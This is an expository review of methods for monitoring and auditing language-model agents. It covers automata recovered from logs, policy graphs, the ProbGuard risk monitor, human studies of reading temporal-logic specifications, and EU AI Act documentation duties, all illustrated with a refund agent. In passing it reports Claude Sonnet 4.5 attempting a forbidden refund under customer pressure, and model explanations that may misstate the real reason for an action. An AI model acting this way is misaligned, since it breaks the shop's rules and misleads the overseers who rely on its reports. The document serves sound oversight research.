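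Predicting failure was harder. The measure is the chance that a failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.5, because failing runs mostly follow the same transitions as successful ones. Cho and colleagues then trained a classifier on how often each run visited each state, the message length and error frequency in each state, and how unusual the transitions were. It scored between 0.77 and 0.94 on eight datasets of real runs.

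Some of that success comes from information that the automaton helps to organise but does not supply. On runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, the classifier scored 0.80, compared with 0.72 for simpler statistics such as run length and action counts. In a separate comparison with a fuller set of statistics, its advantage was only 0.02.

A monitor meant to detect failing SWE-agent runs early flagged 95.5 percent of the runs that failed, and 86 percent of the runs it flagged did fail. But 84 percent of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have given a slightly higher F1 score, 0.914 against 0.904.

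### Policy graphs

The automaton for the refund agent records the sequence of actions but little about the circumstances. A *policy graph* describes each state by facts that a person chooses, such as whether the agent has verified the order. A program uses recorded runs to estimate *P*(*a* | *s*), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that state *s*′ follows.

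*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses these probabilities to answer questions about an agent's purpose. The user proposes a *desire*, which is a set of states and an action that would fulfil the desire in those states. For the shop, the desire could be to call issue_refund once a manager has approved the amount. The *intention* in a state is the probability that an agent in that state will go on to fulfil the desire.

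Suppose a customer with a verified order wants $180. In the shop's logs, the agent asks for approval in 90 percent of such cases and closes the rest. Managers agree 80 percent of the time, and the agent closes the case if they refuse. After an approval, it pays in 95 percent of cases. The intention to pay is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. If the user wants to hear only about intentions above 0.5, the program can answer three questions:

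- **What does the agent intend to do?** Pay the refund, because 0.68 is above 0.5.
- **How?** The program repeatedly picks the next state with the highest intention, which gives a plan: ask for approval, then pay.
- **Why ask for approval?** Asking raises the intention from 0.68 to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook and deliver onion soup. For one agent, the program found an intention above 0.5 in 77 percent of the time steps, and the expected chance of fulfilment in those steps was 91 percent. In another kitchen, the agents that delivered soup had such an intention only about 15 percent of the time, because they appeared idle for most of it. Periods without a recognisable intention can be informative. In one run, an agent had none for about 80 steps, and the researchers found that it was stuck because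 its partner had not passed it a plate.

An "intention" here is only a probability of reaching an outcome. Even an agent that moved at random appeared to have intentions in the very rare states where random moves tended to lead to success, and its expected chance of fulfilling them was high. The graph also can't be used to explain why an agent didn't do something it has rarely or never done in that state, because the log contains too little evidence of what would have followed.

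### State machines from neural networks

Researchers extracted state machines from neural networks long before language-model agents existed. Most of this work used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as memory.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) describe a program that tests whether a network accepts particular sequences, proposes an automaton, and then searches for a sequence that the two classify differently. The program uses each such sequence to improve the automaton. Some networks had classified every training and test example correctly without learning the intended rule, and the search quickly found sequences that they misclassified.

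Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied recurrent networks that play video games. They passed each network's memory through a small set of units that can each be only −1, 0 or 1, so the memory has finitely many states. They then recorded the transitions between these states and merged equivalent states to get a finite-state machine. For Pong, three memory states and ten kinds of observation were enough for perfect play. They also found from the machines that the networks for some games made no real use of their memory, and that those for others made no real use of what was on the screen.

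Recovering state models from behaviour remains a small part of the research on explaining agents that learn by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, nine of which approximate an agent's behaviour with a graph. The nine include Koul and colleagues' work and an earlier paper on policy graphs.

Unlike methods that only read logs, Weiss and colleagues' method can try sequences that have never occurred. Logs contain only examples of what happened, and Cho and colleagues cite a 1967 result by Gold that such examples alone, however many there are, can't in general identify the automaton that produced them. A shop with access to its agent can partly overcome this limit by running the agent in a test environment on cases missing from the log, such as a customer who falsely claims that a manager has agreed.

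### Predicting violations with ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns of violations before they happen. Each state is a combination of yes-or-no facts, which for a household robot could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The monitor counts the moves between states in recorded runs to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. It uses this chain to calculate the chance that the robot will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. In one example, the chance was 86 percent and the threshold 90 percent, so the monitor added a warning to the agent's prompt, which could lead the robot to turn off the stove before leaving.

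ProbGuard can assign some probability to moves that have never been observed. By default, it adds one to the count of every move that its designers consider possible. If a robot has left a state 28 times, always for the same next state, and one other move is possible, the estimate for that other move is 1/30, or about 3 percent. The automaton in the refund example would treat an unobserved move as impossible.

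Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini.

| Response when the risk is too high | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the robot | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the robot | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the robot | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the robot | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
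| Warn the model | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the model gave a much better balance between safety and task completion than stopping the robot. It led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at the 50 percent threshold.

In seven scenarios with a simulated car that used other software instead of a language model, ProbGuard warned before every violation. With a threshold of 30 percent, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned an average of 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario. With a threshold of 70 percent, the longest average warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate on safe runs rose to 100 percent, so the longest warnings have little practical value.

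Each model came from only 30 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating the chance of a violation to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the car and 530 to about 100,000 for the robot. A 10-point margin would still be too imprecise for a rule that an agent breaks once in a thousand runs. The calculation also assumes that the states include everything relevant. If the shop's states left out the manager's approval, ProbGuard would assign the same risk to approved and unapproved refunds.

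Cho and colleagues compared their classifier with their own version of ProbGuard on five datasets. The classifier scored 0.82 on average at predicting failure, and ProbGuard scored 0.64. But nobody had written safety facts for these datasets, so the researchers used the agent's last action as the state. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how ProbGuard performs with well-chosen facts.

### Measuring fidelity

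A model's *fidelity* is how closely it matches the agent's behaviour. Replay fitness measures only part of this, because a model that accepts everything gets a perfect score. In Cho and colleagues' tests, one standard learning method produced an automaton with a single state and a fitness of 1.000. A second measure, *precision*, therefore checks how much behaviour a model accepts that it should reject.

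On eight datasets, Cho and colleagues' automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of real traces whose steps had been shuffled. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the researchers deleted one step from traces of τ²-bench agents, the automata still accepted 39 percent of the phone-company traces, 23 percent of the airline traces and 20 percent of the shop traces. This is a serious weakness for compliance work, because a skipped approval would appear in a trace as a missing step.

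Averages can also hide rare, dangerous actions. Suppose the shop's log records large refunds as a separate action, and in ten of 10,000 five-step runs the agent pays a large refund immediately after verification. A model that lacks this transition but matches everything else fails on one step in each of those ten runs, or ten of 50,000 steps in total, so its replay fitness is still 0.9998.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found a similar problem with *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the agent's next action is, given the model's current state. Lower entropy normally indicates a better model. In their example, a traffic light is yellow 50 percent of the time, red 45 percent and green 5 percent. The agent should go up only on green, and it always goes up then. On yellow it goes left, and on red it goes left, down or right at random. One model separates green from the other colours, so it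 correctly records when the agent goes up. Another separates red but merges yellow with green, so on green it predicts only a one-in-eleven chance that the agent goes up. Because green is so rare, this second model still has the lower average entropy, at 0.95 bits compared with 1.15 for the first.

In one of the kitchens, the policy graph with the lower entropy for the agent's actions also reproduced the agent's performance less well. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built substitute agents that chose actions using only a policy graph's probabilities. With a graph that recorded what the agent's partner was holding, which had an entropy of 1.57 bits, the substitute lost about 108 points, the original pair's entire average score. The substitute matched the original when the graph instead recorded where the partner stood, although that graph's entropy was 1.65 bits.

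A performance test can also miss a rare violation if the violation doesn't affect the score. A shop should therefore measure fidelity separately for actions that could do serious harm, and read the runs that contain rare transitions.

### Permission and future behaviour

A recovered model summarises what an agent has done, which can differ from what it is permitted to do. The automaton recovered from the three refund traces rejected a proper request for approval and accepted a double payment. More traces would probably have added the missing request, but they would not have removed the double payment, because further examples never remove transitions from such a model.

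Training or a new model can change how an agent acts, so whether past behaviour predicts future behaviour is partly an empirical question. Using τ²-bench's runs of the same tasks by four language models, Cho and colleagues built an automaton from one model's runs and replayed another's on it. Average fitness was 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the shop and 0.990 for the phone company. Changing the language model had little effect on which actions followed which, probably because the tools, tasks and instructions stayed the same.

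Signs of failure carried over less well between models. A classifier scored 0.88 on average when trained and tested on the same model, but 0.79 when trained on a different one. The worst pairing scored 0.54, close to guessing. The experiment didn't cover updates that add a tool or rewrite the instructions, which could change the order of actions much more. After any update, the steps that don't fit the old automaton are a good place for a reviewer to start.

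### Comparing the written and recovered models

*Process mining* studies business processes through their event logs. One branch, *conformance checking*, compares logged traces with a model of the intended process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes three main techniques. Rule-based methods test each rule separately. Token replay moves markers through the model as the trace proceeds and counts the steps where a marker is missing or left over. Alignment finds the permitted trace closest to the logged one and lists the differences. If an agent verified an order, paid $180 without approval and closed the case, an alignment with the refund table would show a missing request_approval between the first two steps.

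The shop can also compare its table with the automaton from the three traces.

| Sequence | Refund table | Recovered automaton | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| a blocked refund, then a request for approval | permitted | accepted | nothing |
| verification, then a request for approval | permitted | rejected | test whether the agent ever does this |
| closing a new case at once | permitted | rejected | test it if such cases matter |
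| a successful refund, then a request and a second refund | forbidden | accepted | search the original traces |

The last row requires the original traces because merging can create paths that no agent ever took. Here the search would find no double payment, so the fault would be in the recovered model and the shop would have no violation to investigate. Checking the traces directly against the table avoids such false leads. The recovered model is still useful for summarising thousands of runs and for finding common behaviour that nobody considered when writing the table.

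*AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to language-model agents by treating each tool call as an event tied to particular objects. This method can detect runs that reach the right result by the wrong procedure, like the τ²-bench runs described earlier. In the paper's example, an agent gives the same answer to a question about a program in two runs, but searches the code first in only one.

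## Studies of how people understand specifications and explanations

Comparing a trace with a specification can produce an explanation as well as a verdict. When the harness blocks the $180 refund on order 5521, a program can work out from the refund table why the call failed and what would have to change. That answer is useful only if people understand it and somebody has checked that the table is right. Researchers have tested how well people understand such explanations and check specifications, mostly with students and volunteers in simple simulated worlds.

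### Computing an explanation for the blocked refund

When the agent first proposed the $180 refund, the case was in the Verified state and no manager had approved anything. The explaining program needs only that recorded state, the proposed call and the refund table. For a case that is still open and unpaid, it can reduce the table's rows for issue_refund to three yes-or-no facts:

- *v*: the shop has verified this order
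- *s*: the amount is at most $100
- *a*: a manager has approved exactly this amount for this order

The table permits the call when *v* ∧ (*s* ∨ *a*) is true. Here *v* is true, while *s* and *a* are false. The program then takes three steps.

1. It finds the part of the guard that fails, which is (*s* ∨ *a*). In words, the case is in Verified, and $180 is above the $100 limit without a manager's approval.
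2. It looks for the smallest change that would permit the call by switching one fact at a time, and tries pairs only if no single switch works. Making either *s* or *a* true is enough, so the customer could accept $100 or less, or a manager could approve $180.
3. It searches for the shortest permitted path to the $180 payment, trying one-step sequences before two-step ones. No single step works. The shortest path is request_approval for $180, followed by issue_refund for the same amount.

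The program treats the two changes in step 2 as equally small, but they have different consequences for the customer. A $100 payment would move the case to Paid, where the agent can only close it, so the customer would lose the other $80. The program therefore needs input on which facts the person asking is willing to change. The path in step 3 is also not guaranteed, because the manager may refuse.

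The same formula can be used to answer "what if" questions. If the manager had approved $120, *a* would still have been false for a $180 call, and the harness would have blocked it. The formula also shows that the later refund went through only because of the approval, since *a* was true and *s* was false.

A longer specification has too many combinations of facts to try them all in practice, a problem known as state explosion. But with 30 facts, there are only 30 ways to change one fact and 435 ways to change two, so a program can try just these small changes, which are also the easiest for people to follow.

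When nobody has written a specification, a program can compute similar answers from recorded runs. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for teams of simulated robots that have learned to cooperate. To explain when robots 2 and 4 complete task C, their program separates the situations in which the robots did so from the others and finds the shortest logical formula that distinguishes the two groups. The answer might be that a robot must complete task A first and that task B *may* also be necessary. B's role can be uncertain because each robot acts on its own and no shared clock orders their tasks, so the records may not show whether B came before C. For a "why not" question, the program compares the user's scenario with the successful cases and reports the missing conditions.

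These answers can present habits as rules, like the automaton recovered from the refund traces. If the shop's agent had written a note before every refund, such a program might list the note as a condition for refunds.

### Why the agent proposed the refund

The calculation accounts for the harness's decision but not the agent's choice. Under the same table, one language model might ask for approval immediately while another might try to pay first.

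The shop could ask the model for its reasons, and the model might reply that it believed a manager had already agreed. A reviewer can check whether a manager had agreed, but not whether this belief led to the call, because the model writes its reply afterwards and the reply may not match the process that produced the call.

Rerunning the case can test such a reply. In the earlier example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden refund after a customer threatened to complain. Suppose the model's explanation was that it had misread the rule. The shop could replay the conversation many times with and without the threat. If the model attempted the refund far more often with the threat, then the threat influenced its choice and the explanation omitted that influence.

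In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of using a language model to explain another agent's behaviour. Their agents searched a simulated disaster site, where an engineer cleared rubble and a medic treated victims. Some agents cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they could, while others explored every room first. The researchers had programmed these strategies, so they knew the right explanations.

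The hardest cases were moves that fitted both strategies. Given examples of an explore-first agent's past situations and actions, GPT-4 identified the strategy in none of 20 such cases. It assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people, as a sensible agent in a disaster might. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the relevant rules from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions trained to imitate the agent. With these rules, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases but named the agent's immediate goal correctly in only seven.

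These results show that a model can produce a plausible explanation from its expectations about the task. They don't measure how faithfully current models report their own reasons, because GPT-4 is an old model and was explaining a different program's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues warn that even their better explanations may not match the agent's decision process. An auditor should therefore store a model's stated reasons separately from the computed explanation and treat them as claims to test.

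### Judging whether a specification is good enough

A computed explanation can be correct even when the rule behind it is wrong, so somebody has to judge the specification itself. Researchers often claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

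In one study, 62 adults, most of them from a pool of volunteers from the general public, each saw a game of capture the flag on a grid. A specification limited how the blue team could move. It was written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for numbers and time intervals. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, which meant avoiding the red players, reaching the flag and bringing it home. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a losing plan. A manager who signs off the refund table faces a similar question, since every run the table permits has to be acceptable to the shop.

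Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 percent.

Siu and colleagues showed participants each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. The format did not significantly affect accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't fully explain participants' errors, because the English version didn't use them.

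The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher than the other 49, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and some of the 13 did badly. As a group, these 13 were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a specification is sound.

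People were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

If so, making people work through more examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 people, who each judged ten specifications. Two of the three groups had to build example runs before answering. They needed three winning runs that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", and one losing run that satisfied it to answer "invalid". One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether each run satisfied the specification.

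| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Build runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Build runs with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although building runs took much longer. Overall accuracy averaged 65 percent. This isn't directly comparable with the 45 percent in the earlier experiment, because this one had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

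Without feedback, 34 percent of the submitted runs broke the specification. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have submitted runs that satisfied it than people who correctly rejected it. Three winning runs don't show that a specification prevents losing ones. Similarly, a manager could try a $40 refund, a $180 refund with approval and a case that closes without payment, and all three would work under a faulty table that also lets an approval for $180 cover a payment of $1,800.

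One participant found a better approach by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it. A manager could similarly imagine an agent trying to lose the shop's money. Hurley and colleagues also suggest having software show reviewers edge cases automatically. A model checker can supply some of these, but only for requirements that somebody has already written down.

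### Misreading temporal logic

People who review formulas directly also have to understand the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing linear temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The team surveyed students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew the logic. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

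| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and it is also where a mistake does more damage, because the harness will enforce whatever the formula means. Several of the misconceptions would affect the refund rules:

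- Many people believed that "*x* until *y*" can be true even if *y* never happens. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in 2022 showed this misconception when putting formulas into English. A reviewer who shared it would miss the fault in the earlier first attempt at the refund rule, ¬*r* U *a*, which demands an approval in every session.
- The most common writing error was to leave out "always". A formula that means "if there is a refund, notify the customer next" applies only to the first step of a session unless "always" comes before it. If the agent starts by verifying the order, the formula is true whatever happens later.
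- Some students assumed that facts stay the same unless a formula changes them. That is correct for STRIPS-style descriptions of actions but not for temporal logic, so a designer who uses both could easily make this mistake.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built a tutoring program around such misconceptions. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) instead uses language models to write the formulas and to explain to readers which part of the original requirement each part of a formula expresses. It also discusses timelines that show when each condition applies. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, consider the wider problem of checking AI-generated expressions in a language the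 user may not fully understand.

People can also avoid formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user only accepts or rejects example runs. In the paper's example, the user accepts a run with a pickup followed by a delivery, and rejects one where both happen at the same moment. The program then looks for formulas that fit these answers but give different results for some other run, such as two pickups followed by one delivery, and shows the user that run to accept or reject. The shop could settle the earlier question of two $90 payments under one $180 approval this way.

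Questions about one run are probably easier than questions about every possible run. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the survey data from Greenman and colleagues and found that the respondents judged single runs more accurately than Siu and colleagues' own participants had judged whole specifications. The comparison is rough because the respondents had all studied the logic and chose between two answers instead of three. They also showed signs of the same bias, with more difficulty recognising runs that broke a formula than runs that satisfied it.

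### Asking about an agent's behaviour

People who can't write temporal logic may still be able to search with it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) uses menus to let the user choose how a video clip of an agent should start and end, and optionally add a constraint on what happens in between. The program translates these choices into a temporal logic formula for finite traces and finds matching clips. An auditor of the refund agent could search the same way for sessions that start with a verified order and end with a large payment, with no approval in between.

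In the first of two studies, 40 people recruited online matched queries with clips or written descriptions of a car on a simulated highway. After about ten minutes of training, they chose from four answers to each question. About 90 percent answered correctly on four of the six questions. Most errors came from confusing positions such as "behind" and "in front of", or from ignoring the constraint on the middle of the clip. Ignoring that kind of constraint would be serious in an audit, because "no approval in between" is a constraint on the middle.

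The other study asked 13 graduate students to find out what made a car start trying to hit other cars. Eight students used queries, and five watched a fixed series of clips that another program had selected as important. The correct answer combined two facts about the car's position, and the researchers scored answers from 0 to 3.

| Group | Average score before using the clips | Average final score | Found the exact cause |
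|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| Fixed clips | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The groups were too small for a statistical test, and the students with queries had more room to improve because their first guesses were worse. The students' comments explain why choosing the clips might help. One student with fixed clips said that even 100 more wouldn't help, because they needed evidence that could prove their idea wrong. Students with queries could search for such evidence, although a search that finds nothing shows only that the recordings contain no matching case.

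Boggess and colleagues recruited 20 people through university mailing lists to test their summaries of robot teams. Participants answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. They answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the summaries, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate diagram for each robot. The separate diagrams didn't show how the robots cooperated, so participants had to work this out themselves.

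A further 21 people used the computed answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict what the robots would do. They did significantly better on all three types than with explanations from an older method. The older explanations lacked the "may" conditions, so some of the improvement probably came from extra information rather than clearer wording. An auditor of several agents would need the same information about uncertain order, particularly if the agents keep separate logs.

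Training might also help people predict what an agent will do. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two robots chose their routes in small grid worlds. One robot delivered packages and tried to avoid mud. After seeing correct routes, one group practised predicting new ones. A second group also explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes came from common mistakes in an earlier study.

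All three groups then took a test, and 30 people returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The thesis's abstract suggests that explaining and correcting wrong routes improve memory, and those two groups improved slightly between the tests while the third got worse, but the differences were not significant. Only eight to 12 people per group took the later test, so larger groups might reveal a benefit.

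### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

People's ratings of an explanation often disagree with tests of what they learned from it. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants preferred the English text to the formulas and decision trees, although it didn't make them more accurate. With the new summaries of robot teams, people answered more questions correctly but rated the summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. With the computed answers, performance and all seven ratings improved.

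In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 29 participants predicted a simulated rescuer's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with explanations that GPT-4 had written from the decision rules as with no explanation. These explanations did about as well as ones written by a human expert.

The odds were 14 times as high as with explanations that GPT-4 had written from the agent's past situations and actions. Together, these figures suggest that people predicted worse with the explanations from past actions than with none. Yet they rated the two kinds about equally helpful. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the accurate one. They also couldn't reliably identify invented details.

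People may also prefer explanations that agree with them. In Narayan's pilot of the teaching experiment, participants often rated practice questions as more informative if the answers confirmed what they already believed. A customer or auditor might be less satisfied with an explanation that corrects their mistake, even if they learn more from it.

Studies still often use ratings as evidence. *SpecSyn* (2026) presents a system that writes specifications for programs. Seventeen graduate students rated its specifications about as highly as the correct reference specifications for helping them understand the code. This shows that the students found the specifications acceptable, but testing their understanding would require asking them what the code does with particular inputs.

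The shop could test its own explanations in this way. After a customer reads why the harness blocked the $180 refund, the shop could ask whether a $95 refund would have gone through, and whether a manager's approval for $150 would allow a $180 refund. According to the refund table, the answers are yes and no. If the shop relied only on a satisfaction survey, it might choose a friendly explanation that customers misunderstand.

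### From students and grid worlds to auditors

None of these experiments tested auditors of deployed agents. The participants were mostly students or paid volunteers, and the agents moved through small grids or drove on a simple simulated highway. Siu and colleagues do not treat their accuracy figures as estimates of how well people would check real robots. Their participants were new to the task and didn't know how often specifications in the game were valid. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, whereas a professional who approves a faulty specification could lose a job or cause an accident.

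Auditors would know the business, have more time than the participants in the 2023 experiment, and be able to question the staff who wrote the rules. They also often judge one recorded run at a time, and a monitor can do much of that work for them. In other ways their task would be harder. The specifications in the experiment had between 17 and 49 symbols each, while each Soteria benchmark needed dozens of formulas. A real shop's customers also respond to what its agent does, whereas the red players in the experiment never moved.

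The tendency to approve is more likely to generalize to other settings than any particular percentage. Siu and colleagues note that earlier researchers found it among computer scientists who used a different specification language, and the reanalysed survey data also showed signs of it. The tendency could be even stronger in an audit, because an auditor may read hundreds of compliant records before reaching a violation, whereas half of the specifications in the experiment were invalid.

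Professional experience might counteract this. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who practise finding cases that satisfy the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Researchers could test this directly by giving such people real agent records with some planted violations, then measuring how many violations they find and how often they wrongly accuse a compliant agent, with and without computed explanations. Some planted cases should follow every written rule but still cause harm, because in those cases the computed explanation would correctly show that the specification permitted each action.

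## What documentation, laws and standards ask for

An auditor who has the records of a thousand refunds also needs to know which rules applied at the time, what each term in the rules meant, and where the harness got its facts. A shop can keep this information in a file with the agent. Several laws and official guides require parts of such a file, but they differ on whether it must state what the agent may do or only what it did.

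### A file for the refund agent

The file begins with the table of states and permitted actions. If a program generates this table from the rules that the harness loads, the table will stay consistent with them. Each row needs an entry that someone who didn't build the agent can use. Here is the entry for refunds in the Approved state.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | R6, version 7: in Approved, the agent may call issue_refund for the verified order if the amount is at most $100 or exactly the approved amount |
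| Next state | Paid if the payment succeeds; otherwise Approved |
| Terms and their sources | *Verified order*: the number the harness stored when the shop's database confirmed the owner. *Approved amount*: the figure in the approval service's reply. *Amount*: the argument in the call |
| Assumptions | The payment service reads every amount in dollars. Refunds can reach it only through issue_refund |
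| Owner | The head of customer service sets the rule, and the payments team maintains the code |
| History | Version 7 took effect on 3 March. Version 6 accepted any amount once a manager had approved a refund |
| Known gaps | A payment that times out counts as failed, so a second attempt could pay the customer twice. Approvals don't expire |
| Link to the log | Each decision stores R6, version 7 and a hash of the loaded table |

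The link to the log matters because one version may permit a payment that the next forbids. Suppose managers approve $120 on each of two orders and the agent pays $180 on both, the first on 2 March and the second on 4 March. Version 6 permitted the first payment, but version 7 forbids the second. A server that nobody restarted might still have been running version 6 on 4 March, so the date alone doesn't explain what went wrong. The hash identifies the version that was running, which lets the auditor tell whether the shop failed to install the new rule or the new rule's check failed.

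The owner can say what a rule was meant to do, for example whether R6 should let the agent pay only $90 after a manager has approved $180.

The file should list known gaps so that the auditor can see where the log isn't enough. For payments that timed out, the auditor would compare the log with the payment service's statement. The file should also name the language model and the version of its instructions. Neither is part of the specification, but a reviewer needs both to rerun a case and investigate why the agent proposed a particular call.

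### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a much shorter card, with six questions. Five correspond to their conditions for an audit, and the sixth concerns missing logs. They filled in a partial card for Aegis, the program whose delays they measured. The last column shows how the shop might answer.

| Subject of the question | Aegis | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the record | tool calls with arguments, output, time and decision | all calls to the four tools, with the same details |
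| Phases covered | allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation between agents | allowed and blocked calls and approvals, but not work by human colleagues |
| Rules a program can check | configurable rules, with the decision stored beside each call | the refund limit and the approval rule |
| Responsibility | the immediate caller and session, with only part of the chain behind them | the agent and the approving manager |
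| Protection from changes | signed, hash-chained entries | hash-chained entries, with the newest hash stored elsewhere |
| Missing logs | no built-in recovery | the payment service can confirm payments but not approvals |

The shop's answers would be the same if its limit were $10,000 instead of $100. A buyer could therefore use the card to learn whether an audit is possible, but an auditor would need the full file to do one. The card would make a good first page for that file.

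Nian and colleagues want research papers, benchmarks and marketplaces for agent skills to publish such cards, and they suggest that agent frameworks generate part of each card automatically. Their framework covers only rules that a program can check. It does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, so the shop should list that rule among the known gaps.

### When the EU AI Act applies

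The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main documentation duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and safety components of some regulated products. An agent that only handles refunds would not normally be high-risk, but one that decided on loans to individuals could be. The refund agent must still meet a simpler transparency duty. Since August 2026, customers must know that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

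The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and set it at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers' two main stated reasons were that the technical standards were late and that the national authorities that will supervise the rules were late too.

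A system on the market before the date that applies to it falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation doesn't say whether giving an agent a new language model or payment tool counts as a significant change. A company that relies on the exemption for older systems would need a version history to show what it changed and when.

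### What the AI Act requires

Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and lets authorities assess it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, starting with the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the part on design, which covers the system's general logic, its expected output, and the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, notes that the documentation must also describe human oversight measures.

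A state and action table would describe an agent's general logic well. A few pages of prose with a diagram might also meet the requirement to describe that logic, even though no program could check an action against them. Smaller companies may also use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and assessment bodies must accept.

Other companies hold some of the necessary facts, such as how a payment service reports a timeout. The amended Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This requirement doesn't cover free, open-source tools, so a provider that uses one has to establish such facts itself.

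Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In the full text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, the events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
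- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, have a detailed minimum list of what to log. Their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, presents a similar list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A company that followed it for a lending agent could log all four items and still omit the approval it needs to show that a loan followed the rules. According to the guide, organisations using a system must keep its logs for at least six months.

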